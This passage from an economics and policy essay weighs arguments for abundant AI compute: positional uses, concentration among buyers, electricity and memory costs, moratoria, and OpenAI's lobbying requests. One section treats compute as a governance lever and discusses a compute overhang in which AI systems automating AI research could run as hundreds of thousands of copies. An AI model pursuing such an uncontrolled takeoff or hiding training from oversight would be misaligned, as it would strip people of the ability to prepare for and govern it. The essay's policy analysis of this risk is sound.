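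The tenant does so badly because the model assumes that the 180th hour is as useful as the first. Legal research probably doesn't work like that, since further hours may add very little once an AI system has found the relevant law and checked the lease. Suppose instead that the quality of each side's case is h ÷ (h + 10), where h is its hours, and that its chance of winning is its share of the total quality. At $2 an hour, the landlord's case has a quality of 0.90 and the tenant's 0.50, so the tenant wins 36 per cent of the time. At $1 an hour, the tenant's chance rises to 41 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as the price falls further.

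Whether abundant compute helps the weaker side therefore depends on how soon more of it stops improving that side's case. This may happen quickly in a routine eviction but take much longer in a large commercial dispute, where lawyers can always ask for another search through millions of documents.

Bargaining raises the same problem. If a seller would accept $8,000 for a car and the buyer would pay $10,000, their agents compete over how to divide the $2,000 difference, and better agents on both sides don't make it larger. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose to stronger ones in such negotiations. It mentions two possible remedies: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would be hard to use against an insurer or a landlord,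 because a customer or tenant with a claim can't choose a less capable opponent.

Trading may be the most positional use. If two firms spot the same mispriced share, the faster one takes the profit, and doubling both firms' compute won't change which one is faster. In the earlier example of 100 GPU-hours, the trading firm bid up to $12 an hour. Suppose $10 of that would come from other traders' losses and only $2 from making prices more accurate. The firm's 50 hours would then be worth $100 to society instead of $600. The laboratory, which bid $5 an hour, would be the better user, but the highest-bidder method would still choose the trading firm.

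Martin Weitzman's comparison of prices and rations assumes that one person's use of a good doesn't reduce the value of anyone else's. If many uses of compute are positional, meaning their value depends on how much compute rivals have, adding supply does less good than his formula implies, and taxing or limiting those uses could leave everyone better off.

### When better is simply better

In many other uses, one person's access to a stronger model doesn't make others worse off. If AI helps a doctor at a rural clinic recognise a rare disease, the patient loses nothing because a city hospital has a better model. The same is true of translating a letter or explaining how to take a medicine. For these uses, abundance works much as Altman says. A cheap model that gives a correct answer is worth nearly as much as an expensive one, and more people can afford it.

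The value of an AI tutor depends partly on whether other children have one. A child who learns fractions from a tutor can use them whatever other children know, but if that child is competing for one of 50 places at a school, the other applicants' tutors matter a great deal. Cheaper tutoring could raise every applicant's knowledge without changing who gets in.

Business competition can also be positional for firms while benefiting their customers. Maria, the taqueria owner in Frazier's example, has a larger competitor that uses AI to improve its supply chain and undercut her prices. If Maria gets the same tools, she may gain no advantage over the competitor, but people in Laredo get cheaper tacos. The contest with her landlord's lawyer has no such benefit for others, unless better arguments also lead courts to fairer decisions.

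Agents may even reduce some existing inequalities. Sharp and colleagues suggest that they could fill in forms and find benefits that poor people are entitled to but never claim, since paperwork is a greater burden for people who can't pay somebody to do it. *The Agentic Web* similarly argues that agents could weaken the great power online platforms have over their users by comparing prices or moving a person's data elsewhere. A model doesn't have to be the best available to do these jobs, as long as it works reliably and acts for the user.

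People with few alternatives may also come to depend more on such agents. If a usage cap stops an agent halfway through a benefits claim, a rich user can buy more tokens or hire a lawyer, but a poor one has to wait. Cheaper compute would raise the caps and make such interruptions less common, even if it didn't change who wins in court.

### How much compute the largest buyers hold

Who gets AI also depends on who can buy the chips and servers. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that the world was spending a little over $1 trillion on AI infrastructure that year and would spend more than $2 trillion in 2028. At the pace of their first three quarters, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would invest about $750 billion in 2026, or roughly 70 per cent of his total for the year, though some of that money is not for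 AI.

These companies own most of what they build but rent much of it to others. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will use about a third of the compute that comes online in 2026. He expects their share to keep growing because they earn more from compute than it costs them. A megawatt of compute costs about $10–15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A rival that could earn only $20 million per megawatt would have to stop bidding once the rent reached that level, while Anthropic could continue.

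A rough calculation shows what "most of the world's compute" by 2028 would require. It uses JPMorgan's estimates of AI chip shipments for 2025 to 2027 and assumes that shipments reach 30 million in 2028. If the two companies had the use of a quarter of the chips shipped in 2025, a third in 2026, half in 2027 and two-thirds in 2028, they would have almost exactly half of the chips shipped over the four years. Their share of computing power would be somewhat higher because newer chips are faster.

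To get there, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid companies that own the data centres and want the chips for themselves. Google already puts DeepMind's research ahead of its cloud customers, and Meta trains its own models. Such companies may refuse to rent out their chips even at a very high price.

Dylan Patel's comparison of revenue and cost also relies on averages, but a company's bid for one more megawatt depends on how much revenue that megawatt would add. Suppose a company earns $50 billion from 1 gigawatt and would earn $70 billion from 2. It would average $35 million per megawatt across both, but the second gigawatt would add only $20 million per megawatt. The rival that earns $20 million per megawatt could match its bid. The extra compute might also go into training, which brings in no revenue until the new model is ready.

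Not all events since August have matched his predictions. Anthropic is giving up its 50,000 rented H200s, though these are older chips and the company may have become choosier about what it rents.

If he is right, most of the public could get little from a flood of chips. He and Dwarkesh Patel also discussed how AI companies are moving compute from serving customers to research. If one company bought most of the new supply and used it to train its next model, customers would have little more compute than before. They might benefit later from a better model, at whatever price the company set.

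### Is a flood from a few sellers enough?

The case for abundance depends on sellers who keep building even though it lowers their own prices. As the earlier example showed, a lone seller would stop expanding well before it had served everyone willing to cover the cost. Economists use a standard method dating back to Antoine Cournot in 1838 to estimate how much a few rivals would increase supply. If n identical companies each decide how much to supply, and demand follows a straight line, together they supply n ÷ (n + 1) of the amount supplied under full competition. One company supplies half, two supply two-thirds, three three-quarters and ten 91 per cent.

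In this model, a market with three large sellers would supply three quarters of the compute that fully flooding the market would, and the missing quarter would have gone to the poorest paying customers. Three is about the right number, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive most of the spending on access to AI models. The model assumes that the companies don't co-operate and can all expand at the same cost.

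Competition has clearly had some effect. Fortune (2026) reported that the average price OpenAI's customers paid for tokens fell 38 per cent from the start of August to early September 2026, and Anthropic's fell 22 per cent. But Anthropic still charged nearly twice as much as OpenAI, and its price had not gone much below 90 cents since June. Its customers evidently don't see the two companies' products as interchangeable, which gives Anthropic some freedom to keep prices up.

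Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, thinks competition has kept access to AI fairly broad so far. In a speech covered in IANS's *Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026), he said that more competition could give small businesses low-cost skills and information, but that if a few developers came to dominate, much of the gain would go to their owners. *What if the doomers are wrong and AI solves everything?* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) goes further, arguing that inequality may deepen even if AI solves the hardest problems in science. For example, a patient could benefit from a new drug without owning any part of the company that profits from it.

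SpaceX's November price cut provides some direct evidence for Altman's side. Scarcity had cost small customers more than large ones, and a fairly mild surplus removed most of the difference.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another check on the large sellers. Any company with GPUs can offer the same model, so no single seller controls the price. The threat of switching can hold prices down even if few customers switch, and according to Fortune, only 3.6 per cent of businesses on Ramp's platform used open or Chinese models. Sharp and colleagues caution that a free model does not come with free compute or engineers. A clinic without its own would still have to pay a provider to run the model, but could choose among several. Many of the best open models also come from China, whose companies get less than a tenth of new compute by Dylan Patel's estimate, so good new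 ones could become scarce.

A start-up can rent servers and sell access to an open model within weeks, but training a leading model takes billions of dollars and a place in the queue for chips. Speakers at a Brookings Institution panel in December 2025 warned that control of compute, data and large models was becoming more concentrated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that whoever controls this infrastructure will decide whether entrepreneurs or a few dominant companies build the applications that run on it. SpaceX, the most important new supplier, rents much of its compute to Anthropic and Google, so its arrival has increased the supply but done little to spread it among more developers.

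A crash could reduce the number of sellers further. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares the AI boom with the railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their failed rivals unless regulators act first. A small cloud company that bought a bankrupt data centre would probably rent the GPUs cheaply to anyone, including the clinic, but OpenAI or Google might keep them for their own models.

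## Costs of a fast build-out for other people and for safety

Altman's argument also depends on a fast build-out doing less harm than the shortage it would end. Data centres compete with households for electricity and with phone makers for memory chips. Some people who worry about dangerous AI also think scarce compute has benefits.

### What has happened to electricity bills

The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in Washington, DC, and 13 states, including Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, at prices set by auction, and customers cover the cost through their bills. In July 2026 the auction price reached the regulators' cap of $325 per megawatt per day, and the total cost came to $16.4 billion, according to PJM (2026). PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability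 standard. The grid's independent market monitor attributed about $6.3 billion of the total to data centres, Carrier Management (2026) reports.

Data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 per cent, to wholesale electricity prices in the first seven months of the year, according to the monitor's figures in Utility Dive (2026). A household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Much of this money pays for demand that may never arise. In the previous auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres was for ones that had not yet been built, Utility Dive reported.

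National studies of earlier years suggest the opposite. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a study from the power industry's research institute EPRI, found that data centres lowered the average household's electricity price by about 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Simply comparing states could mislead, because developers may choose places where power is cheap. The study therefore estimated the effect using the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Companies later laid fibre-optic cable along those highways, which attracted data centres, but an old road plan should have little direct effect on today's electricity prices.

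The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres are located. States with long highways also tend to have plenty of land for cheap wind and solar farms, but the result held when the researchers controlled for new power plants of each type.

In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) estimated that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 per cent. They simulated which power plants would run each hour with and without data centres, keeping the set of plants the same. They calculated that the increase could be 20 per cent by 2028 with moderate construction, and 50 per cent if developers built everything they had proposed and used it heavily.

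### How both findings can be right

Wholesale energy is only part of a household's bill. Much of the rest pays for lines and power plants whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity people use. Suppose a grid sells 1 million megawatt-hours a year, has fixed costs of $80 million, and pays $40 for the energy in each megawatt-hour. A data centre then arrives and buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours, which pushes the energy price up to $44. If everyone pays the same average price, the results are:

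| Situation | Fixed cost per MWh | Energy per MWh | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $80 | $40 | $120 |
| Data centre uses spare capacity | $64 | $44 | $108 |
| Data centre needs $30 million a year of new equipment | $88 | $44 | $132 |
| Equipment gets built but the data centre never opens | $110 | $40 | $150 |

The second row resembles the years that Watten and his co-authors studied, when many grids had spare capacity. They warn that shortages of turbines and transformers, or demand that fails to appear, could reverse their result. PJM now looks more like the third row, and its customers are already paying for some of the risk in the fourth. A review by the consultancy E3, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), also describes PJM as an exception to research that found no general link between growing demand and higher prices.

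The bill also depends on how regulators divide the cost. In the third row, households would be no worse off than before if the data centre paid $15 million of the new $30 million and shared the rest. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) gives a more realistic example. In its model, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour when data centres pay towards transmission lines in proportion to their demand at the system's peak, and by 1.87 cents when the rules leave data centres out of that calculation. Infrastructure and electricity use are the same in both cases.

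Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated who paid these costs on American grids. Bot Mutiny's summary of their work, *Cornell Study* (2026), reports that growth in data centres led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs on four large grids in 2025, and that data centres paid 38 per cent of them. Residents paid most of the rest. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). A household could pay some of these new costs and still pay less overall if data centres contributed enough towards the older parts of the grid, but this is less likely where the grid is full.

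### When a higher price needs a rule

If a data centre's demand for power raises the price, its neighbours lose money, but the owners of power plants gain the same amount. Economists usually see no need to correct such price increases, because they work like the price of tin in Hayek's example. Pollution, by contrast, is an externality because it harms people outside the transaction, who are not compensated. Kay and his co-authors found that data centres lead grids to run more of their expensive plants, which often have higher emissions too.

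Sharing the cost of new lines can also create an externality. Suppose a data centre needs a $100 million line and accounts for 10 per cent of the grid's peak demand. If the utility divides the cost among customers by their share of peak demand, the data centre pays $10 million. It will ask for the line even if it could move to a site with spare capacity for an extra $20 million. Other customers then pay $90 million so that the data centre can save $10 million. If the data centre had to pay for the whole line, it would choose the other site.

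High prices in PJM are also attracting little new supply. The July auction secured only 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to old ones, less than a tenth of the shortfall. The price cap is partly responsible, since the price would have reached about $555 without it, according to Techstrong IT. But New Jersey's utility regulator found that obstacles outside the market were also slowing construction (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026, *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*). When nobody can build quickly, a higher price mostly moves money from customers to the owners of existing plants.

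Higher electricity prices also do little to make data centres use less power. An H200 rents for around $5 an hour and uses about 10 cents of electricity in that time. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of that hour by 2 per cent. It would also double the energy part of a household's bill, so households would turn down their heating long before data centres turned off chips.

By the same arithmetic, data centre operators could afford to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a gas plant emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and each tonne does $200 of damage. Running an H200 and its cooling for an hour then causes about 10 cents of damage. An hourly tax of that amount would be small compared with the swings in GPU rents during 2026. Supporters of abundant compute therefore have little to lose from rules that make builders pay these costs, as long as the rules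 don't delay construction.

### Memory chips

AI's effect on memory prices is closer to an ordinary market signal. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's working memory, the chips that hold data while a device is using it. AI chips need a stacked kind that takes about three times as much factory capacity to make, per unit of data, as ordinary computer memory. When the manufacturers switch production lines to the stacked kind, they have less memory to sell to everyone else. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers.

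The resulting price increases are largest, in percentage terms, for cheap devices. Suppose a $200 phone contains $40 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $80. If the price of memory doubles and manufacturers pass on the cost, the cheap phone becomes 20 per cent more expensive and the expensive one 8 per cent. Abundant compute could make AI cheaper while making it harder for poor people to afford a device to use it on.

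Phone buyers have a real grievance, but reserving memory for phones would give manufacturers less reason to build factories. Such a rule would make more sense if the three companies were colluding. Samsung and Hynix admitted to fixing memory prices around 2000. Without evidence of collusion, it would be better to build more factories and give money to people who need a phone and can't afford one.

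### Promises to pay

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to stop data centres from raising household electricity bills, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they will "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need and pay for new power lines and other upgrades. They will negotiate separate rates and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not".

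That last promise matters most because it would protect households in the case described in the fourth row of the table, where a utility builds for a customer who never arrives. But the pledge is voluntary, and many data centres belong to companies that did not sign it in March. It is also hard to keep in a market with a single price, because a company that buys all the electricity it needs from an existing power plant leaves less for everyone else, and the price still rises. Colman, Miller and Long (2026) reported in *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* that energy experts doubted from the start that the pledge would protect households.

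States have more power to enforce such promises. A growing number have adopted special tariffs for very large customers (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026). The bill that the House of Representatives passed in September would reinforce this trend, but it would only make state regulators consider such requirements (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). PJM's market monitor has proposed a separate capacity auction for data centres so that they would bear more of the cost of their own demand.

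PJM is planning what is in effect a priority list. Large new data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to operate flexibly when the grid was short of power. This would suit AI training better than many industries, since an owner can pause a training run and resume it later. It would also protect households' electricity supply without anyone having to judge which AI work is most important.

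### Moratoria

Many communities would rather stop construction than negotiate over who pays. In a Gallup poll cited by Watten and his co-authors, about 70 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre near them. The research project Data Center Watch, cited by the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In Virginia's Prince William County, two developers gave up on a multibillion-dollar project after a court threw out the zoning changes it needed.

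State politicians have also become less supportive of data centres. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that 32 per cent of the data-centre bills in an earlier survey offered or increased incentives for developers, compared with 11 per cent in the 2026 sessions. New York went furthest, and its legislature passed a one-year data-centre moratorium in June as part of a broader bill, which *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium* (French, 2026) describes. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed her own one-year pause by executive order the following month.

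The bill was still on its way to the New York governor's desk in December, and its supporters argued that her pause did not go far enough (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). The bill would require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030 (Burns, 2026, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation*). In Congress, a national moratorium had little support in July (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*).

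A moratorium on data centers works well against noise or heavy water use, because those harms stay near the building, but less well against high electricity prices. A Maryland county adopted a two-year moratorium in 2026, but its residents will keep paying for demand from Virginia because both states are on the PJM grid. New York has its own grid, so a statewide moratorium would do more to limit prices there.

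A pause can also give regulators time to write rules before data centers are built. But some of the burden falls on future users of compute, as Diogo Costa argued, and most of them live elsewhere, which is a good reason to keep a moratorium short. Still, developers would probably have met less resistance if they had paid their full costs from the start.

### Compute as a point of control

The safety objection concerns what people do with the chips after the bills are paid. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why governments might find compute easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI. They list four properties:

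1. Compute is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.
2. It is excludable. A government can stop a chip from reaching a buyer, while anyone can copy data or an algorithm.
3. It is quantifiable, so officials can count chips and estimate what they can do.
4. A few companies dominate the making of advanced chips and the machines that produce them.

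Some AI laws set a threshold at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so completing such a run in that time would take about 32,500 H100s and more than 30 megawatts of electricity. The run would be difficult to hide in a warehouse but easier to hide inside a large AI company, since it would have used 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI had in 2025.

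Better algorithms weaken this kind of control. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 32,500 H100s today would take about 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argues that training compute is a poor guide to risk because small models often outperform much larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer, which a limit on training would not cover.

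Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that greater efficiency lets more people afford to reproduce an existing ability, but also lets the companies with the most compute develop more advanced ones. Those companies will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first. Controlling compute can give society a few years to prepare before the ability spreads, but it can't stop the spread permanently.

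A flood of chips would shorten that period. If chips also became four times cheaper in two years, the run that needed 4,000 H100s would cost as much as 1,000 do today. Officials could still watch the largest data centres, but many more buyers could do dangerous work in small ones.

### The compute overhang

Altman once used the supply of compute as an argument for building AI quickly. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, he wanted the "takeoff", the period in which AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it, to be slow enough for people to solve safety problems as they appeared. He thought building AI sooner would help slow the takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less spare compute for developers to add suddenly once they knew how to use it.

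A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely replied that such a plan would create the very overhang Altman had warned about. The two men's reasoning starts from the same premise:

| Step | Altman in 2023 | Lovely in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
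| Shared premise | Spare compute makes a takeoff faster and more dangerous | The same |
| Where spare compute comes from | Chips get cheaper and more plentiful while the world waits for AI | Investors pay for many more chip factories |
| Conclusion | Build AI soon, before compute piles up | Don't flood the world with chips |

Lovely is right that it is hard to hold both of Altman's positions, because someone who wants AI to arrive while compute is scarce should not also try to end the scarcity. Altman's best defence is that an overhang consists of unused compute. If developers use each new batch of chips as soon as it arrives, their models improve in many small steps and no overhang builds up. For example, a company that trains its best model on 100,000 GPUs but could get 200,000 could suddenly double its training compute. If it later owns 1 million and already trains on 800,000, it can add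 at most a quarter.

This defence works for training but fails for the more worrying case, in which AI systems take over AI research. Suppose a system as good as a human researcher needs ten GPUs. A company with 200,000 GPUs could run 20,000 copies, and one with 2 million could run 200,000. Either company could reassign GPUs that were answering customers' questions the day before, as Google did for a training run in 2024.

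Building AI sooner also brought more chips sooner, which weakens Altman's original argument. He assumed that compute would pile up whether or not anyone built better AI. Some of it would have, since chips were improving anyway, but the success of ChatGPT persuaded investors to pay for much of the build-out. By 2026 the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and the $7 trillion that seemed absurd in 2024 had become a few years' spending.

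A crash could create a literal compute overhang. If demand collapsed and left millions of chips idle, a company that then found a much better algorithm could rent them cheaply and scale up within weeks. Steady growth in compute, matched to demand, would be safer than a boom followed by a glut. Friar's plan for OpenAI is closer to this than Altman's plan to flood the market.

Lovely thinks scarce compute may limit the speed of a takeoff, because even a very capable AI would have to wait for factories to make more chips. The delay is useful only if people use it to do things like test models or write rules. Scarce compute also might not slow a takeoff if AI researchers found ways to do much more with the chips they already had.

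### The safety case for wide access

Altman now puts more weight on a different danger, the concentration of control over AI. In an August 2026 interview covered in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026), he said he worried about AI escaping human control, but also about frightened people who would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave a few companies or individuals in charge. Wheatley took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who favours stronger regulation.

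Cheap compute can help people defend themselves. Suppose finding a serious flaw in a hospital's software takes $10,000 of compute. A criminal group that expects a $1 million ransom will pay for the search, but a small hospital may not. If the price falls to $100, the hospital can search too, and it can start before the criminals do because it has access to its own systems. The lower price will also attract new criminals, so the hospital benefits only if it can fix flaws about as fast as other people find them.

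Defenders can often repair software within days, but biological threats take longer to counter. If AI helped someone design a dangerous virus, a vaccine would take months to develop and longer to distribute, even with unlimited compute. Wide access is therefore a better policy for cybersecurity tools than for models that could help make biological weapons. For models that could do both, vetting users is a reasonable compromise.

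Concentrated power is also a serious worry. A government that decided who could buy chips could deny them to its critics, and established companies could lobby for licences that keep out new rivals. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that controlling compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommended exempting small users. The American plan to cap chip exports by country gave one government a say over how much AI most of the world could build.

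But a flood of chips doesn't prevent concentration by itself. If OpenAI and Anthropic end up using most of the world's compute, as Dwarkesh Patel expects, a few people will have great power over AI even without a licensing system, and Altman's worry will apply to them too.

The effect on power also depends on the kind of limit. OpenAI could easily afford a $5 million licence, but the fee could ruin a start-up. A duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations affects only developers that can afford tens of thousands of GPUs. A cap on the size of training runs would bind the leading companies first and give smaller ones a chance to catch up. But the government would need inspectors inside data centres to enforce it, and somebody would have to make sure the government obeyed the cap too.

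## Whether the abundance argument serves developers' wish for weaker regulation

Critics of the abundance argument often object to who makes it and what policies they want. Sam Altman says the world needs far more compute, and his company, OpenAI, sells what the compute produces. OpenAI then cites the need for compute when it asks governments for fewer rules and more public support. The objection goes beyond motives, because a person could agree with everything Altman says about building and still ask why a state shouldn't require safety reports.

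OpenAI also has mixed interests in a glut of chips. The company buys most of its compute from others and sells tokens, so a glut would cut its costs, while CoreWeave, which rents chips out, would lose revenue. But OpenAI has committed to spend about $1.4 trillion. If compute became cheaper after it signed the contracts, rivals that bought later would have an advantage. OpenAI therefore gains most from a flood of compute if somebody else pays for part of it.

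### The critics

Altman's remark at BlackRock's summit that people will buy intelligence "from us on a meter" spread widely on social media in May 2026. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* (2026) describes the reaction, much of which concerned what would happen if a few companies controlled advanced reasoning. Dellinger took Altman's comparison with utilities as a quiet admission that AI would need public subsidies. That reads a lot into the comparison, since many utilities cover their costs from customers' bills. A more awkward implication for OpenAI is regulation, since governments usually limit what a utility may charge and require it to serve everyone in its area.

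The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the public cannot hold the AI industry to account without confronting those companies' power. Its leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, wrote a Wall Street Journal article in November 2025 headlined "You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business".

OpenAI's own statements have sometimes helped its critics. In Axios' *OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"* (2024), Lehane, the company's chief lobbyist, said people should want OpenAI to succeed because democratic societies would then succeed "by definition". Axios compared this with the General Motors chief who said in 1953 that what was good for the country was good for his company, and vice versa. Lehane's claim is stronger because it rules out the possibility that OpenAI could do well while the public does badly.

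### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made its requests in two long submissions to the White House. On 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025) sent proposals for the government's AI Action Plan. On 27 October, Lehane (2025) responded to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), which had asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. A company answering that request will naturally complain about rules, but OpenAI also asked for a wider tax credit and relief from state laws, which are matters for Congress.

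The table sorts the main requests by their likely effect on the supply of compute.

| Request | Date in 2025 | Effect on compute | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and environmental reviews | March, October | Adds | Neighbours have less time to object |
| Faster grid connections and new power lines | March, October | Adds | Depends on who pays for the lines |
| Priority orders for turbines and transformers | March | Adds for data centres | Other buyers wait longer |
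| Government purchases of compute | March | Adds some | Taxpayers pay, but get compute |
| A 35 per cent tax credit for data centres and AI servers | October | Adds some | Taxpayers pay part of the cost |
| Loans and guarantees | March, October | Adds some | Taxpayers carry part of the risk |
| Bans on Huawei chips in allied countries | March | Reduces | Buyers have fewer suppliers |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | March | Little or none | Authors lose a claim to payment |
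| Preemption of state laws on the safety of advanced models | March, October | Little or none | States lose power over AI companies |
| Secrecy for technical data shared with federal testers | October | None | The public learns less |

In its March submission, Google made largely the same points as OpenAI, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025).

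The requests about permits and the grid follow directly from the abundance argument. Lehane pointed to a Midwestern power line that took 13 years to complete. He also wanted earlier connections for data centres that agreed to cut their use at peak times, much as PJM now plans. In a September 2025 infrastructure plan, OpenAI (2025) complained that slow permits let other countries build factories "at a scale and speed we can't currently match". Some of these rules protect people, though. Lehane wanted quicker approvals under the Clean Air Act, but people who live next to a data centre's backup generators may want the generators checked.

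Although Altman dislikes central planning, OpenAI was willing to have governments allocate its suppliers' goods and some of its own compute. The Defense Production Act allows the government to make manufacturers fill certain orders first, and Lehane wanted it to cover gas turbines, transformers and switchgear for data centres. Washington used the same kind of priority list for metals in the Second World War. A priority order doesn't create another transformer, so a hospital or a housing development might have to wait for the one it had ordered. Lehane also suggested requiring AI companies to give "meaningful amounts of compute to public universities".

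The proposed bans on Huawei chips would reduce the world's supply of compute. OpenAI gave security reasons, which may be good, but a company that only wanted to flood the market with compute would not ask governments to ban a supplier.

### Who would pay for the tax credit

The American tax credit for chip factories refunds 35 per cent of what a company invests in them. Lehane wanted Congress to extend it to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that OpenAI would be among the largest beneficiaries. OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on the Stargate data centres, so the credit would be worth $175 billion if all of that spending qualified.

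A credit like this would add compute, but it is an expensive way to help people who can't afford any. In the earlier example, suppose $2.50 of the $3 cost of a GPU-hour pays for the chip and the building. The credit covers 35 per cent of that, or about 88 cents, and competition brings the price down to roughly $2.13. The clinic can pay only $2, so it still can't buy any. Taxpayers contribute $131 towards the 150 hours that the trading firm, the software company and the laboratory use. Giving the clinic the extra dollar an hour it needs would cost $50 and let it buy its compute.

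Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025) urged Congress to tie any support to measurable public benefits. In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), Tom Wheeler proposed that any public money for AI infrastructure come with a duty to serve all customers on fair terms from the start. When the US government gave railroad companies land and cheap loans in the 1860s, it demanded good terms only for its own freight and passengers. Farmers in towns with a single line could pay twice as much per ton for a short journey as other shippers paid for a longer one on a route with competition. Congress created a regulator to stop such discrimination in 1887, after the railroads had exploited their position for decades.

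He mistakenly lists computing capacity among goods that, like data, people can share without using them up. Once one customer uses a GPU-hour, no one else can. But his condition doesn't depend on this claim, and fair terms matter more when capacity is limited.

### The backstop

The request that caused the most trouble came from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, she said the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance AI chips. According to a letter to Altman from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar answered "Exactly". That evening, Friar wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says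 Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*.

The next day Altman posted a statement, which CIOL (2025) reproduces in part. He wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", and that if it failed, other companies should take over its customers. He accepted guarantees for chip factories, which he considered a different matter. In a podcast released that same day, he had called the government "the insurer of last resort" for AI. He explained that he had meant catastrophes such as a huge cyberattack. But Common Dreams quotes him as giving "various financial crises" as his examples, which makes the explanation harder to accept.

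The statement is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's March submission. There, after describing how expensive data centres were, Lehane had supported "government offtake and guarantees" as a way to get money into AI infrastructure. Altman's best defence is that Lehane was endorsing ideas the administration had already proposed, and stressed their value to newcomers. Warren also noticed that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but left room for guarantees to the whole industry, which would benefit OpenAI more than most companies.

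The following table shows why critics took the matter seriously. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million. Its owners put in $20 million and borrow the other $80 million with a government guarantee. The project is equally likely to end up worth $150 million or $30 million. The example ignores interest.

| Result | Value of project | Owners' gain or loss | Taxpayers' gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
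| Success | $150 million | +$50 million | None |
| Failure | $30 million | −$20 million | −$50 million |
| Average | $90 million | +$15 million | −$25 million |

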